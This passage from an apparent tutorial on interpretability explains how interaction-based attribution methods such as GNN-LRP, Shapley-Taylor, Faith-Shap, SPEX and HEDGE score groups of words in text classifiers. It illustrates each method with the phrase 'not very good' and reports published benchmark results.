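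Mutually exclusive queries avoid this problem. No two are true for the same set, so every weight is 1, as in the table that began with "not AND good". We can also refine one query without changing the others. Splitting "not AND good" by whether "very" is present gives −0.9 and −3, which sum to the original −3.9. This is additive agreement between levels of detail, but the parts are conditions on the text rather than stretches of it, so a display can't colour them as words and phrases.

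Dividing each interaction equally among its members, as the Shapley value does, is also a choice. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) describes a larger family of scores, the Harsanyi set, which allows any nonnegative shares that sum to 1. All of these scores, including the Shapley value, satisfy completeness.

If we gave "not" all of every interaction it takes part in, it would score −4.4 and "very good" would score +3. These scores sum to −1.4, and merging "very" and "good" would not change them. They also match how a reader might describe the phrase: praise that "not" reverses. However, the analyst has to decide in advance that "not" acts on the other words, which is part of what we wanted to learn from the explanation. It is also unclear which word should receive the interaction in "never fails", where both are negative.

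### Relevance walks

The terms can come from masking or from a second method, which leaves the text intact and traces the prediction back through the network. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020) developed this method in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* for graph neural networks, which take a set of linked nodes as input and update every node at each layer with information from its neighbours. A transformer such as BERT works similarly if we treat its tokens as nodes that are all linked by attention.

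The method, GNN-LRP, builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the output and divides it among the neurons of the layer below according to how much each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input. Ordinary LRP adds up the shares that arrive at a neuron before passing them on, so it loses track of the route each share took. GNN-LRP scores each route separately. These routes are called walks, and each is a sequence of one word per layer, such as "not" at the input, then "good", then "good" again at the top.

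With two layers of exchange, "not good" has eight walks, because each walk visits three positions and has two choices at each. Suppose the walk that stays on "not" scores −0.5 and the one that stays on "good" scores +2. The mixed walks that start at "not" total −2, and those that start at "good" total −1. All eight sum to −1.5, the output, but the score of "good" depends on which walks we count:

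| Walks counted for "good" | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Those that start at "good" | +1 |
| Those that stay on "good" | +2 |
| Those that visit "good" at any point | −1 |

Adding up the relevance of all walks that start at a word gives that word's ordinary LRP score. A phrase's score is always the sum of its words' scores, because every walk has exactly one starting word. In *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework to Explain Neural Network Latent Structures*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) compare this to probability theory, where summing joint probabilities gives the probability of a single event.

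For groups, GNN-LRP counts the walks that stay inside:

$$R_S=\sum_{W\subseteq S}R_W$$

Symbolic XAI defines the term for a set T as the sum of the walks that visit every word in T and no other words. R_S is the sum of the terms for all subsets of S, just as v(S) is the sum of the interactions within S. Queries therefore work the same way whether the terms come from walks or interactions.

The two sources can give different scores for the same query. A walk that stays inside "very good" passes through hidden states that the network computed with "not" present, so R_S is not the network's output on that phrase alone. Using walks avoids running the model on unnatural masked text, but it weakens the meaning of NOT. BIFOLD describes the score for "good" without "not" as the contribution "good" would have had if "not" were absent. This is correct for masking, but with walks the score measures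 the influence of "good" that bypasses "not" in a text that still contains it.

Walks also limit the size of interactions. A walk through two layers visits at most three words, so walk scores for a two-layer network include no four-word terms, although masking the same network could reveal some. Walk scores also depend on the rule for dividing relevance and the settings the analyst chooses for it, just as masking depends on the placeholder.

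### Group scores and summed scores on a sentiment model

Schnake and colleagues (2020) directly compared summing word scores with scoring a group of words by its walks. The model was a two-layer graph network trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, with each sentence supplied as a parse tree. In one test, they rebuilt sentences one word at a time, always adding the word that the explanation predicted would raise the output most, and averaged the output across the steps. In the other, they removed words while trying to change the output as little as possible, and averaged the change.

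| Method | How it scores a group | Adding words (higher is better) | Removing words (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LRP | sum of word scores | 19.58 | 21.16 |
| GNN-LRP | sum of walks inside the group | 20.05 | 20.12 |
| GNNExplainer | sum of scores for links between words | 20.23 | 20.37 |
| Random order | none | 15.27 | 22.89 |

Scoring walks with GNN-LRP worked better than summing LRP's word scores in both tests. When words were added, LRP achieved most of the possible gain over a random order, and GNN-LRP increased that gain by only about a tenth. When words were removed, GNN-LRP's gain over random was 60% larger than LRP's. GNNExplainer, which also takes links between words into account, performed about as well as GNN-LRP. The results support scoring combinations rather than single words, but don't show that walks are the best way to score them.

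GNN-LRP used a different query to suit each test. To choose which word to add, it used isolation, counting the walks that stay within the words already present plus the new one. To choose which word to remove, it used removal, counting the walks that would be lost because they visit at least one removed word.

In the Symbolic XAI paper, Schnake and colleagues examine how the choice of query affects evaluation metrics. In the running example, if we add words in order of their isolation scores, we add "good", "very" and then "not", and the output averages (2 + 3 − 1.4)/3 = 1.2. If we use their removal scores instead, we add "very" first, and the average falls to 0.53. Both orders come from the same interactions, so a poor result may mean only that the query did not match the test.

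### Labels given with and without context

Human labels also differ in how much context the annotators saw. Schnake and colleagues compared two queries for scoring a sub-sentence, one that excludes the surrounding words and one that includes its interactions with them. They tested both against labels from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, whose raters saw each phrase alone, and Movie Reviews, whose annotators saw the whole review.

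The query that excludes the context gives "very good" a score of +3 and should, by design, match the treebank better. The query that includes the context is the better candidate for the Movie Reviews labels. An annotator looking for evidence that a review is negative would probably mark all of "not very good", which fits the score of −0.9 for "very good" when the context is included.

The comparison consists of plots without correlation coefficients, so it supports only a qualitative conclusion about which query fits which labels. An appendix to the preprint describes the two queries the wrong way round, but the definitions in the main text are correct. The Movie Reviews labels record which passages support a label but not how strongly, so they can't be used to test the size of a score.

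*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same contrast to models that classify cells. The study used Cell2Sentence, which turns a cell into a "sentence" of gene names ordered by how active the genes are, so that a language model can process it. The version tested was built on Gemma2-2B and took 1,000 genes per cell as input. The study also tested scGPT, a model designed for gene data.

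Rezaei Jafari and colleagues chose four pairs of closely related blood cell types. Each pair shares two marker genes, which biologists use to identify both types. The researchers explained the difference between the two types' logits for cells that the models classified correctly. Without context, the shared markers scored close to zero in every pair. In full context, their scores varied widely and often shifted towards one of the two types. The researchers conclude that the shared markers become informative mainly through their interactions with other genes.

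That conclusion is plausible, since markers common to both types shouldn't distinguish them on their own. But the two queries cover very different amounts of the computation. Without context, the score includes only terms that involve no genes other than the two in the query, out of about a thousand, and two genes chosen at random might also have scored close to zero. The study doesn't report a comparison with random pairs for the queries, although its gene regulation experiments show that conclusions can depend strongly on the baseline.

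### Searching for a query

Symbolic XAI can also search for the query that best summarises a prediction, so the analyst doesn't have to supply one. The search can be pictured as writing 1 for each set where a query is true and 0 where it is false, then correlating that list with the terms.

The phrase "not very good" has seven terms. Among queries that join two words with AND and may use NOT, "good AND NOT not" has the highest correlation (0.74) and "not AND good" has the lowest (−0.76). A search for reasons to call the text positive would therefore return the first query, and a search for reasons to call it negative would return the second, though both describe the same negation.

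A longer formula can fit better without being a better explanation. The formula "not AND good AND NOT very" has a correlation of −0.79 because it is true only for the largest negative term. But it excludes "very", which is in the text, so it doesn't show how the three words work together.

Schnake and colleagues applied the search to common constructions, including the "A but B" sentences on which BERT was almost equally accurate given the whole sentence or only B. Running the model on part of the text is a useful way to check any formula the search returns. If a formula that ignores A is a good summary, masking A should rarely change the label.

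### Cost and the four-feature limit

The number of walks grows exponentially with the depth of the network. A group of three words in a twelve-layer model has 3¹³ walks, about 1.6 million. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) showed that the walks inside a group can be summed without listing them. The method passes relevance back through the network once and, at every layer, keeps only what reaches words in the group. The computation for one group then grows in proportion to the depth.

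They also proposed a score that includes walks that leave the group, but reduces a walk's weight each time it steps outside. In their experiments, this ranked nodes better than counting only the walks that stay inside. The score is another compromise between treating a phrase in isolation and treating it in context, and it adds another setting to choose, the size of the reduction. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) addressed a related problem by finding the highest-scoring walks without computing all the others.

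With these methods, computation no longer grows exponentially with depth, but it still does with sentence length. A twenty-word sentence has more than a million sets of words, and a search may need the terms for all of them. Schnake and colleagues consider sets of at most four features, which reduces the number to 6,195. The number of possible queries grows even faster. There are 128 possible selections of terms for three words, 32,768 for four and more than two billion for five.

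The limit leaves part of the output unexplained unless larger terms are negligible. It also affects the two readings of a phrase differently. A five-word idiom has no terms under the all-words reading, so it would score 0 even if the model treated it as a unit. Analysts can avoid this by using whole phrases as features, but then they must choose how to divide the text before the search begins.

### Choosing a query after seeing the scores

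With so many queries available, an analyst can usually find one that supports the explanation they expect. For "very good" in "not very good", they can report +3 as evidence that the classifier detects praise, or −0.9 as evidence that it accounts for the negation. A reader who sees only one of these scores can't tell that another query gives a conflicting one.

Choosing the query before computing any scores and using the same query for every text in a study both remove much of this freedom. A set of mutually exclusive queries that covers all the terms is also harder to use selectively, because the scores must sum to the output and omitting one leaves a gap. The strongest check is to make a prediction that could be wrong and test it. For example, if "not AND good" scores −3.9 in one review, the analyst can predict that "not" should also reverse "good" in other reviews, then run the classifier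 on them.

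## Reporting interactions beside word scores

An analyst who reports one score for "very good" has to choose between isolation, removal and the other options, and readers can't recover the scores left out. Publishing word scores together with interaction scores lets readers work out whichever group score they need. The seven interactions of "not very good" are enough to rebuild the output on every masked version of it. Longer texts have far too many interactions to publish, so any published list is incomplete, and methods differ in how they handle the omitted interactions.

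### Questions that word scores can't answer

Suppose a second classifier gives "not" a score of −4.3 on its own, "very" +0.2 and "good" −1.3. The only interaction is +4, between "not" and "good".

| | Running example | Second classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley values of "not", "very", "good" | −2.3, +0.2, +0.7 | −2.3, +0.2, +0.7 |
| Score of the full text | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| Score with "not" masked | +3 | −1.1 |

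The word scores don't distinguish the running example's classifier from the second one, although masking "not" reverses the label only in the first.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a related and more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. Linearity means that if a model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

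Suppose someone sees only the attributions and must decide whether the model's output rises or falls when a feature increases slightly. Let specificity be the worst-case chance of recognising a rising model, and sensitivity the worst-case chance of recognising a falling one. Then

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss already reaches this limit, with one half for each. The limit also applies to distinguishing any other two behaviours near the input.

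Even in a model with one input, the attribution does not determine how the output responds to small changes in that input. If the input moves from a baseline of 0 to 1 and the output goes from 0 to 2, completeness fixes the attribution at +2. The output could still be rising when the input reaches 1, or it could have peaked earlier and be falling. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a flexible enough family of models contains a model for every combination of attribution and local behaviour.

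The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously in a neighbourhood of its actual value and that the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood. The family of models must also be able to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it, as neural networks of reasonable size can. The proof would extend to discrete features with more than a few values, but a word that is either kept or masked has only two. The theorem therefore covers Integrated Gradients on embeddings but not masking. The table above illustrates a similar point for masking.

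Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the worst-case result matters in practice for trained networks, using eight datasets of tables and images. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing at deciding whether to raise or lower a feature to increase the output, and at finding features that the output was sensitive to. The datasets did not include text.

They advise defining the question first and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. To find out whether masking "not" reverses the label, one extra run is better than any list of scores. But interaction scores are more useful when readers can't run the model or when the analyst doesn't know what readers will ask.

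### Representing a classifier with groups

Scores for groups can capture what word scores miss, provided they are the right groups. You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, measure this with insertion error. If α(G) is the published score of group G, the error for a set of words S is

$$\text{error}(S)=\Bigl|\,v(S)-\sum_{G\subseteq S}\alpha(G)\Bigr|$$

This is the gap between the isolation score of S and the sum of the published scores for the groups inside S. You et al. add up this gap over all possible sets.

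They prove a lower bound on this total for sums of two overlapping products when only single features have scores. In the smallest case, x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ with inputs of 0 or 1, the best scores for the three features are 0, 1 and 0, which leave a total error of 2. Giving each of the two pairs a score of 1 leaves no error. The bounds they calculated for larger functions grew roughly exponentially with the number of features.

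You et al. also prove that a polynomial with m terms needs at most m groups to reach zero error, assuming the groups match the terms. They describe the features in these functions as correlated, but the proof depends on the features interacting through multiplication, not on how often the features occur together in data.

The output on masked text is always a polynomial of this kind, with the interactions I(T) as its coefficients. "Not very good" has five non-zero interactions, so five group scores reproduce the classifier's outputs on it exactly. For longer texts, the theorem guarantees that enough groups will reproduce the outputs, but the number needed may be large.

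The method from You et al. builds the groups into a new classifier. For each input, a trained module selects up to 20 groups, each containing a fifth of the features. An existing model scores each group separately, and the prediction is a weighted sum of those scores. The explanation is exact for the new classifier, but it doesn't explain how the existing model handles the full text.

### The Shapley-Taylor index

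To explain an existing classifier, we can set a limit on the size of the groups we report, called the order, and choose a rule for sharing out larger interactions. Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal introduced one such rule in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019). For order k, the score of a group S is

$$\mathrm{ST}_k(S)=\begin{cases}I(S) & \text{if } |S|<k\\[4pt]\displaystyle\sum_{T\supseteq S}\frac{I(T)}{\binom{|T|}{k}} & \text{if } |S|=k\end{cases}$$

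Groups smaller than k keep their own interaction. Every interaction among more than k words is divided equally between the k-word groups inside it. With k = 1, the scores are the ordinary Shapley values. With k = 2, the three-word interaction of −0.9 gives −0.3 to each of its three pairs:

| Unit | Own interaction | Share of the −0.9 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| not | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| very | 0 | 0 | 0 |
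| good | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| not, very | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| not, good | −3 | −0.3 | −3.3 |
| very, good | +1 | −0.3 | +0.7 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.4 |

Adding the scores for "very", "good" and the pair gives 0 + 2 + 0.7 = 2.7, but the true isolation score of "very good" is 3. The missing 0.3 is the pair's share of the three-word interaction with "not", which is absent when the phrase stands alone. Like Integrated Hessians, a list of words and pairs has no separate entry for a three-word interaction.

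Adding every entry that includes "very" or "good" gives the exact removal score, 0 + 2 − 0.3 − 3.3 + 0.7 = −0.9. The result is exact because removing two words from a three-word text leaves a single word, and the index has no error for single words.

The one-player score of "very good" comes out as +0.9, its summed score, instead of +1.05. This conflict comes only from interactions larger than pairs, so a list that stops at pairs never shows it, whatever rule produced the list.

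The equal split comes from averaging over the orders in which words can enter. In each order, an interaction too large for the list goes entirely to the last k of its words to enter. "Very" and "good" are the last two to enter in a third of the orders, so their pair receives a third of the −0.9.

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out that weighting the orders differently would still preserve the total. If the words always entered in reading order, "very good" would receive the whole −0.9 and score +0.1, while the other pairs would keep their own interactions. Completeness therefore doesn't determine which split to use.

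Sundararajan and colleagues add an axiom, interaction distribution, which reserves large interactions for groups of the maximum size. *SHAP-IQ* (2023), which covers several interaction indices, notes that the axiom favours those groups.

Analysts should not simply print ordinary Shapley values beside interaction scores, because the Shapley values already account for the full total, here −1.4. The Shapley interaction index, an older measure designed to extend Shapley values, gives the three pairs scores that sum to −3.35, so a reader who added up the whole list would get −4.75.

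### Faith-Shap

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, choose the scores that best reproduce the output on all masked texts. If E(T) is the score of group T and ℓ is the order, the scores minimise

$$\sum_{S}\mu(S)\Bigl(v(S)-\sum_{T\subseteq S,\;|T|\le \ell}E(T)\Bigr)^2$$

while matching the baseline and the full text exactly. The weights for the other sets are

$$\mu(S)\propto\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

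These weights are largest for texts that keep very few or nearly all of their words. In a twenty-word text, the single-word sets have about five times the total weight of the ten-word sets. With ℓ = 1, the best fit gives the Shapley values.

Faith-Shap pushes a group's score towards the sum of its members' scores, as Zheng and colleagues describe it, but only when ℓ = 1. When ℓ = 2, the sum also includes the interactions between pairs of members.

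For "not very good" and ℓ = 2, the formula gives −0.35 for "not", +0.15 for "very" and +2.15 for "good". The pairs score −0.45 for "not very", −3.45 for "not good" and +0.55 for "very good". The total is again −1.4. This table compares the outputs a reader would rebuild from each set of scores:

| Words kept | True score | Shapley values only | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
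| not | −0.5 | −2.3 | −0.5 | −0.35 |
| very | 0 | +0.2 | 0 | +0.15 |
| good | +2 | +0.7 | +2 | +2.15 |
| not very | −0.5 | −2.1 | −0.8 | −0.65 |
| not good | −1.5 | −1.6 | −1.8 | −1.65 |
| very good | +3 | +0.9 | +2.7 | +2.85 |
| not very good | −1.4 | −1.4 | −1.4 | −1.4 |

Adding pairs reduces the biggest error from 2.1 to 0.3 with Shapley-Taylor and to 0.15 with Faith-Shap. Shapley-Taylor reproduces single words exactly and puts all its error into the pairs, while Faith-Shap spreads the error evenly. As a result, Faith-Shap gives "very" a score of +0.15 even though the word has no effect alone. Shapley-Taylor is the better choice if readers will look up individual words, and Faith-Shap is better if they will add up the scores of groups of words.

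Tsai and colleagues use a team of 11 people to show the danger of fixing the scores of small groups first. A person working alone produces nothing, and a team of two or more produces one unit per member minus 0.2 for each pair. Order-two Shapley-Taylor gives every person and every pair a score of 0, because one person alone and the full team both produce nothing, even though every team of two to ten people has a positive output. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191. These scores describe most teams well but overestimate the output of a person working alone.

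### "Blown away"

Tsai and colleagues applied Faith-Shap to a BERT classifier that predicts whether a film review is positive from its first two sentences. For each review, they sampled 4,000 masked versions and scored words and pairs of words. In "I still remember watching Satya for the first time. I was completely blown away", the pair with the largest score was "blown" and "away", at +0.283.

To see how other indices would treat this pair, consider how much "blown" and "away" reinforce each other when some of the twelve other words are present. Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap both average this quantity over different sets of other words, but with different weights:

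| Index (order two) | Average number of other words present | Weight on the pair standing alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley-Taylor | 4 of 12 | 14% |
| Faith-Shap | 6 of 12 | 3% |

If "blown away" has a strong effect on its own but adds little once the rest of the review has made the classifier confident, Shapley-Taylor will score it higher. This pattern is plausible because the scores explain a probability, which has little room to rise once it is close to 1. The Shapley interaction index also measures the pair with an average of six other words present, but it gives a weight of 8% to the pair on its own.

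In other reviews, some interactions have the opposite sign from the words' own scores. "Never" and "forgot" both have negative scores, but their interaction is +0.818. "Only" and "good" both have positive scores, but their interaction is −0.375. Tsai and colleagues present these as interesting examples, so we can't tell from them how often the largest interactions make sense to a reader.

Faith-Shap also needed fewer model runs to estimate the pair scores to a set accuracy. On 50 texts of fifteen words, it averaged 887 runs, compared with 2,781 for Shapley-Taylor and 3,960 for the Shapley interaction index.

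### SPEX

All these indices score every possible group up to the chosen order. A 300-word review has 44,850 pairs, about 4.5 million groups of three and nearly 20 billion groups of five. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing every group by assuming sparsity, meaning that a few interactions, each involving few words, determine nearly all of the output.

SPEX searches for Fourier coefficients F(T) instead of the AND interactions I(T). They rebuild the output as

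$$v(S)=\sum_{T}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T)$$

so each coefficient counts positively if the text keeps an even number of the words in T, and negatively if it keeps an odd number. Fourier coefficients are less sensitive to noise. Errors in the outputs can add up in an AND interaction, but an error of 0.1 in every output shifts a Fourier coefficient by at most 0.1, because it is an average. Kang and colleagues report that the earlier algorithm from *Learning to Understand*, which searches for AND interactions, fails in practice because it amplifies noise.

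For this search, SPEX chooses which words to mask in each run so that a simple calculation on the outputs sorts all the coefficients into a few hundred buckets and gives the sum for each bucket. If only a few coefficients are large, many buckets will contain just one large coefficient.

SPEX identifies the words behind that coefficient by repeating the runs with a chosen set of words switched from kept to masked or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if this set includes an odd number of its words. For example, switching "not" reverses the coefficient for "not" and "good", but leaves the one for "very" and "good" unchanged. After several switches, the pattern of sign changes identifies the group.

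SPEX takes the switched sets from an error-correcting code, the kind used in digital communications to recover messages from noisy signals. It can therefore identify the group even if small coefficients in the same bucket corrupt some of the signs. SPEX then subtracts the coefficient from the other buckets that contain it, which may expose another coefficient, and repeats the process.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 reviews, 20 in each of eight length ranges, with a DistilBERT sentiment classifier. They measured fidelity with R² on 10,000 new random masks per review. An R² of 1 means the explanation predicts the classifier's output perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always predicting the average output. LIME provides only word scores.

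| Words in review | SPEX | LIME | Faith-Shap, order two | Shapley-Taylor, order two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.82 | −0.30 |
| 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | too slow | too slow |
| 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | too slow | too slow |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | too slow | too slow |

SPEX improved on word scores at every review length, although it left about a quarter of the variation unexplained for reviews of more than 255 words. It used about 100 coefficients for a review of 256 to 511 words, but finding them took more than 35,000 masked texts.

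The high R² values don't guarantee accurate phrase scores. A random mask keeps about half the words, so nearly all the test versions of a 300-word review keep between 120 and 180. Scoring "very good" in isolation means keeping two words, and scoring it by removal means keeping 298, both outside that range. Kang and colleagues did test removal by masking the words each method ranked as most influential. In long reviews, masking the words SPEX chose changed the output more than masking those chosen from word scores. They did not run a similar test for phrases in isolation.

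### ProxySPEX

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs by using the fact that when SPEX finds a large coefficient for a group, the smaller groups inside it usually have large coefficients too. In samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one member from a top-ranked group were also top-ranked.

Gradient-boosted trees suit this pattern well. A decision tree might first test whether "not" is present and then, along each branch, whether "good" is present, so it builds an interaction by extending a smaller one. Boosting adds many small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

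ProxySPEX runs the classifier on randomly masked inputs, trains decision trees to predict its outputs, and calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly. It then keeps only the largest coefficients and can adjust them to better fit the classifier's original outputs. The search for interactions uses the trees instead of the classifier, so examining more interactions doesn't require running the classifier again.

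Butler and colleagues tested the method on 20 reviews of 256 to 512 words, again with DistilBERT. It matched the fidelity of SPEX with about a tenth of the runs, and about 200 coefficients were enough to preserve it. Total time fell only about threefold, because DistilBERT runs quickly and fitting the trees also takes time. The saving should be greater for a large language model, where each run takes longer.

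A phrase can show this hierarchy in its Fourier coefficients even if its individual words have no effects of their own. For example, if "blown" and "away" had no effect separately and an AND interaction of +1 together, the Fourier coefficients for "blown", for "away" and for the pair would be equal in size. Trees do less well when a large coefficient for a set of words isn't accompanied by coefficients for smaller sets within it, as Butler and colleagues confirmed with artificial functions.

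### Can people read the list?

Two hundred coefficients for a 300-word review is far fewer than the billions of candidates, but still a lot to read. Even for a twenty-word sentence, a complete list of words and pairs has 210 entries. Kang and colleagues warn that going through interactions by hand can be slow, and Butler and colleagues accept that interactions are harder to understand than word scores. Both groups call for better visualisation.

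Fourier lists are especially hard to use directly. Readers can't add the entries inside a phrase, as they can with AND interactions, because every Fourier coefficient contributes to every masked text, and masking a word reverses the signs of some contributions. Software can convert the coefficients into AND interactions, Shapley values or Shapley-Taylor scores, but the new list may be longer. For example, one coefficient for five words affects the AND interactions of all 31 groups within those words.

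A display could let readers select a phrase and have software add up the relevant entries. If it shows only the largest interactions, it should also show the sum of those it hides. For example, if it shows the Shapley-Taylor scores for the three words in "not very good" and only the largest pair, "not good", the total is −1.8. Adding a separate entry of +0.4 for the hidden pairs would bring the total back to −1.4. Readers could also tell from this entry that their sum for "very good", now only +2, may be incomplete.

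A few well-chosen interactions can still be informative. Kang and colleagues gave language models a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The models had to judge the statement "You should not pull the lever", and GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. Word scores attributed the error to both occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among those two occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever", which Kang and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model was answering the familiar version of the problem.

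That interpretation is plausible but untested. For a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, SPEX found that many words in the puzzle's last sentence, about not having stretched, counted against the right answer. This is surprising because the sentence gives another reason not to pull the lever. When Kang and colleagues deleted the sentence, accuracy rose from 11.8% to 20.8%.

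## Choosing which words to group

A twenty-word sentence has 210 continuous stretches of words and more than a million possible word sets. No display can show them all, so every phrase score depends on an earlier choice of which groups to score. Most methods arrange the groups in a hierarchy, with single words at the bottom and the whole text at the top. If every group of more than one word divides into two, the hierarchy for a twenty-word sentence has 39 groups.

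"Not very good" contains three possible pairs: "very good", "not very", and "not" with "good". Each pair ranks first under at least one of the methods below.

### Groups from a parse tree

*LS-Tree* (Chen and Jordan, 2019) uses the parse tree to score words. It fits the word scores by least squares, so that their sums over the tree's phrases are as close as possible to the classifier's outputs on those phrases. For "not very good", the phrases are each of the three words, "very good" and the full text. A fit of this kind gives −1.84 for "not", −0.11 for "very" and +1.89 for "good".

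With these scores, "very good" gets +1.78 instead of +3, and the full text gets −0.06 instead of −1.4, because word scores can't reproduce interactions. Chen and Jordan built a second algorithm that uses the scores to measure interactions between parts that join at the same point in the tree. They used it to study words such as "but".

*GrammarSHAP* (Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues, 2022) scores phrases directly, treating each phrase at a given level of the tree as a single feature and running KernelSHAP on that level. In the running example, exact computation would give the Shapley values at the word level and the one-player scores one level up, so the score for "not" would change from −2.3 to −2.45.

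Mosca and colleagues compared GrammarSHAP with adding up standard KernelSHAP word scores, using DistilBERT on film reviews. Only GrammarSHAP picked out phrases whose sentiment opposed the overall label. It took about three minutes per text, compared with an hour for the sums. However, GrammarSHAP also replaces hidden words with mask tokens, whereas KernelSHAP fills them in from other texts, so the grouping may not be responsible for either difference. They compared quality only on a few displayed examples.

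Grouping words by a parse tree requires no runs of the classifier and produces phrases that readers recognise. But the groups depend only on the sentence's grammar, so a classifier that ignores word order would get the same groups as one that has learned negation.

### Merging words from the bottom up

ACD, Singh and colleagues' extension of contextual decomposition, uses the classifier to choose which words to group. It starts with the highest-scoring words and extends a group by one adjacent word at a time, prioritizing the extensions that raise the group's score most.

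If we use isolation scores for the label "positive" in place of contextual decomposition, ACD starts with "good" at +2. Adding "very" raises the score by 1, so ACD forms "very good" next and adds "not" last. Singh and colleagues illustrate their method with the same phrase and hierarchy. With scores for the label "negative", ACD would start with "not", extend it to "not very" and then to the full text, without forming "very good".

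In one example from the ACD paper, an LSTM wrongly classified a negative review as positive. ACD picked out the phrase "a great ensemble cast", which it scored as positive, and a long phrase about failing to lift the film out of the ordinary, which it scored as negative. The score became positive only when ACD joined the two. The network had handled each phrase correctly, so the error seems to lie in how it combined them. A parse tree could have shown the same thing if it happened to contain both phrases.

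### Splitting at the weakest interaction

HEDGE, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2020, works from the top down, starting with the complete text. At each step, it compares every possible way to cut a span in two, cuts where the two halves interact least, and scores the new spans. It repeats this until only single words remain.

The interaction between two neighbouring spans a and b is

$$\phi(a,b)=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-2)!}{(M-1)!}\bigl[f(S\cup a\cup b)-f(S\cup a)-f(S\cup b)+f(S)\bigr]$$

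where f is the output for the predicted label with padding tokens in place of the missing words. S runs over the possible combinations of nearby spans, and M is the number of spans under consideration, including a and b. The expression in brackets measures how much a and b reinforce each other when the spans in S are present, and the fraction averages this over the combinations. Chen and colleagues include only a few neighbouring spans, because the number of combinations would otherwise grow exponentially.

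The classifier labels "not very good" negative, so the running example's log-odds change sign. At the first step there are no other spans, and HEDGE has two cuts to compare:

| Cut | Calculation | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| not / very good | 1.4 − 0.5 + 3 + 0 | 3.9 |
| not very / good | 1.4 − 0.5 + 2 + 0 | 2.9 |

HEDGE selects the second cut, which separates "good" from "not very". It then splits "not very" into "not" and "very", so "very good" never becomes a group or gets a score. HEDGE uses probabilities instead of log-odds, but the probabilities would lead to the same choice, with interactions of 0.63 and 0.56.

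Both cuts break the interaction between "not" and "good" and the one among all three words. The second cut also breaks the interaction between "very" and "good". Emphasising "good" counts against the label "negative", so breaking this interaction as well lowers the total from 3.9 to 2.9. HEDGE separates "very" from "good" because their interaction has the opposite sign from the others, even though the first cut would keep them together.

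Each new span then gets the score

$$\psi(a)=f_{\hat y}(a)-\max_{y\neq\hat y}f_{y}(a)$$

which is the output for the predicted label ŷ minus the highest output for any other label, when only the span remains. This is an isolation score measured from the decision boundary. In log-odds, "good" gets −2, "not very" gets +0.5, "not" gets +0.5 and "very" gets 0. A reader would see a strong argument against the label and a weak one for it, yet the full text scores +1.4. The missing 2.9 is the interaction that HEDGE broke at the first cut.

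Ju and colleagues object that HEDGE ignores the size of negative interactions. It cuts at the lowest value, so it treats a strongly negative interaction as weaker than no interaction. In the earlier redundancy example, "boring" and "disappointing" have an interaction of −2 for the label "negative". All else being equal, HEDGE would separate them before separating two words that don't interact.

When the sign is favourable, the method can find informative phrases. For a positive review containing "not a bad", Chen and colleagues report that the hierarchy for BERT separated out those three words at the first step. The hierarchy for an LSTM missed the link between "not" and "bad", and the LSTM classified the review as negative. They also tried merging spans from the bottom up with the same interaction score, but this worked less well. They attribute this to the early steps, which involve the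 most units and so have the largest errors, and these errors carry over into later merges.

### Groups of separated words

All these methods form only continuous spans. In a sentence such as "I would not, after two viewings, call this film good", the smallest span that contains both "not" and "good" has eight words, so no level of the hierarchy can show those two words together on their own. The span's score includes the negation, but also any effect of the six words in between.

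Ju and colleagues call this restriction the connecting rule and propose a method, HE, that drops it. HE repeatedly merges the two groups that most affect each other's scores, wherever they are in the text:

$$\phi_{ij}=\bigl|A(c_i)-A^{-c_j}(c_i)\bigr|+\bigl|A(c_j)-A^{-c_i}(c_j)\bigr|$$

A(cᵢ) is the score of group cᵢ, and A with the superscript −cⱼ is its score when group cⱼ is hidden. Because of the absolute values, groups that weaken each other count as strongly related.

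The removal score of "not" is −4.4 in the full text and −0.5 when "good" is hidden, a change of 3.9. Hiding "not" changes the score of "good" by the same amount. The change is 0.9 for "not" with "very", and 0.1 for "very" with "good". HE therefore merges "not" and "good" first, then adds "very".

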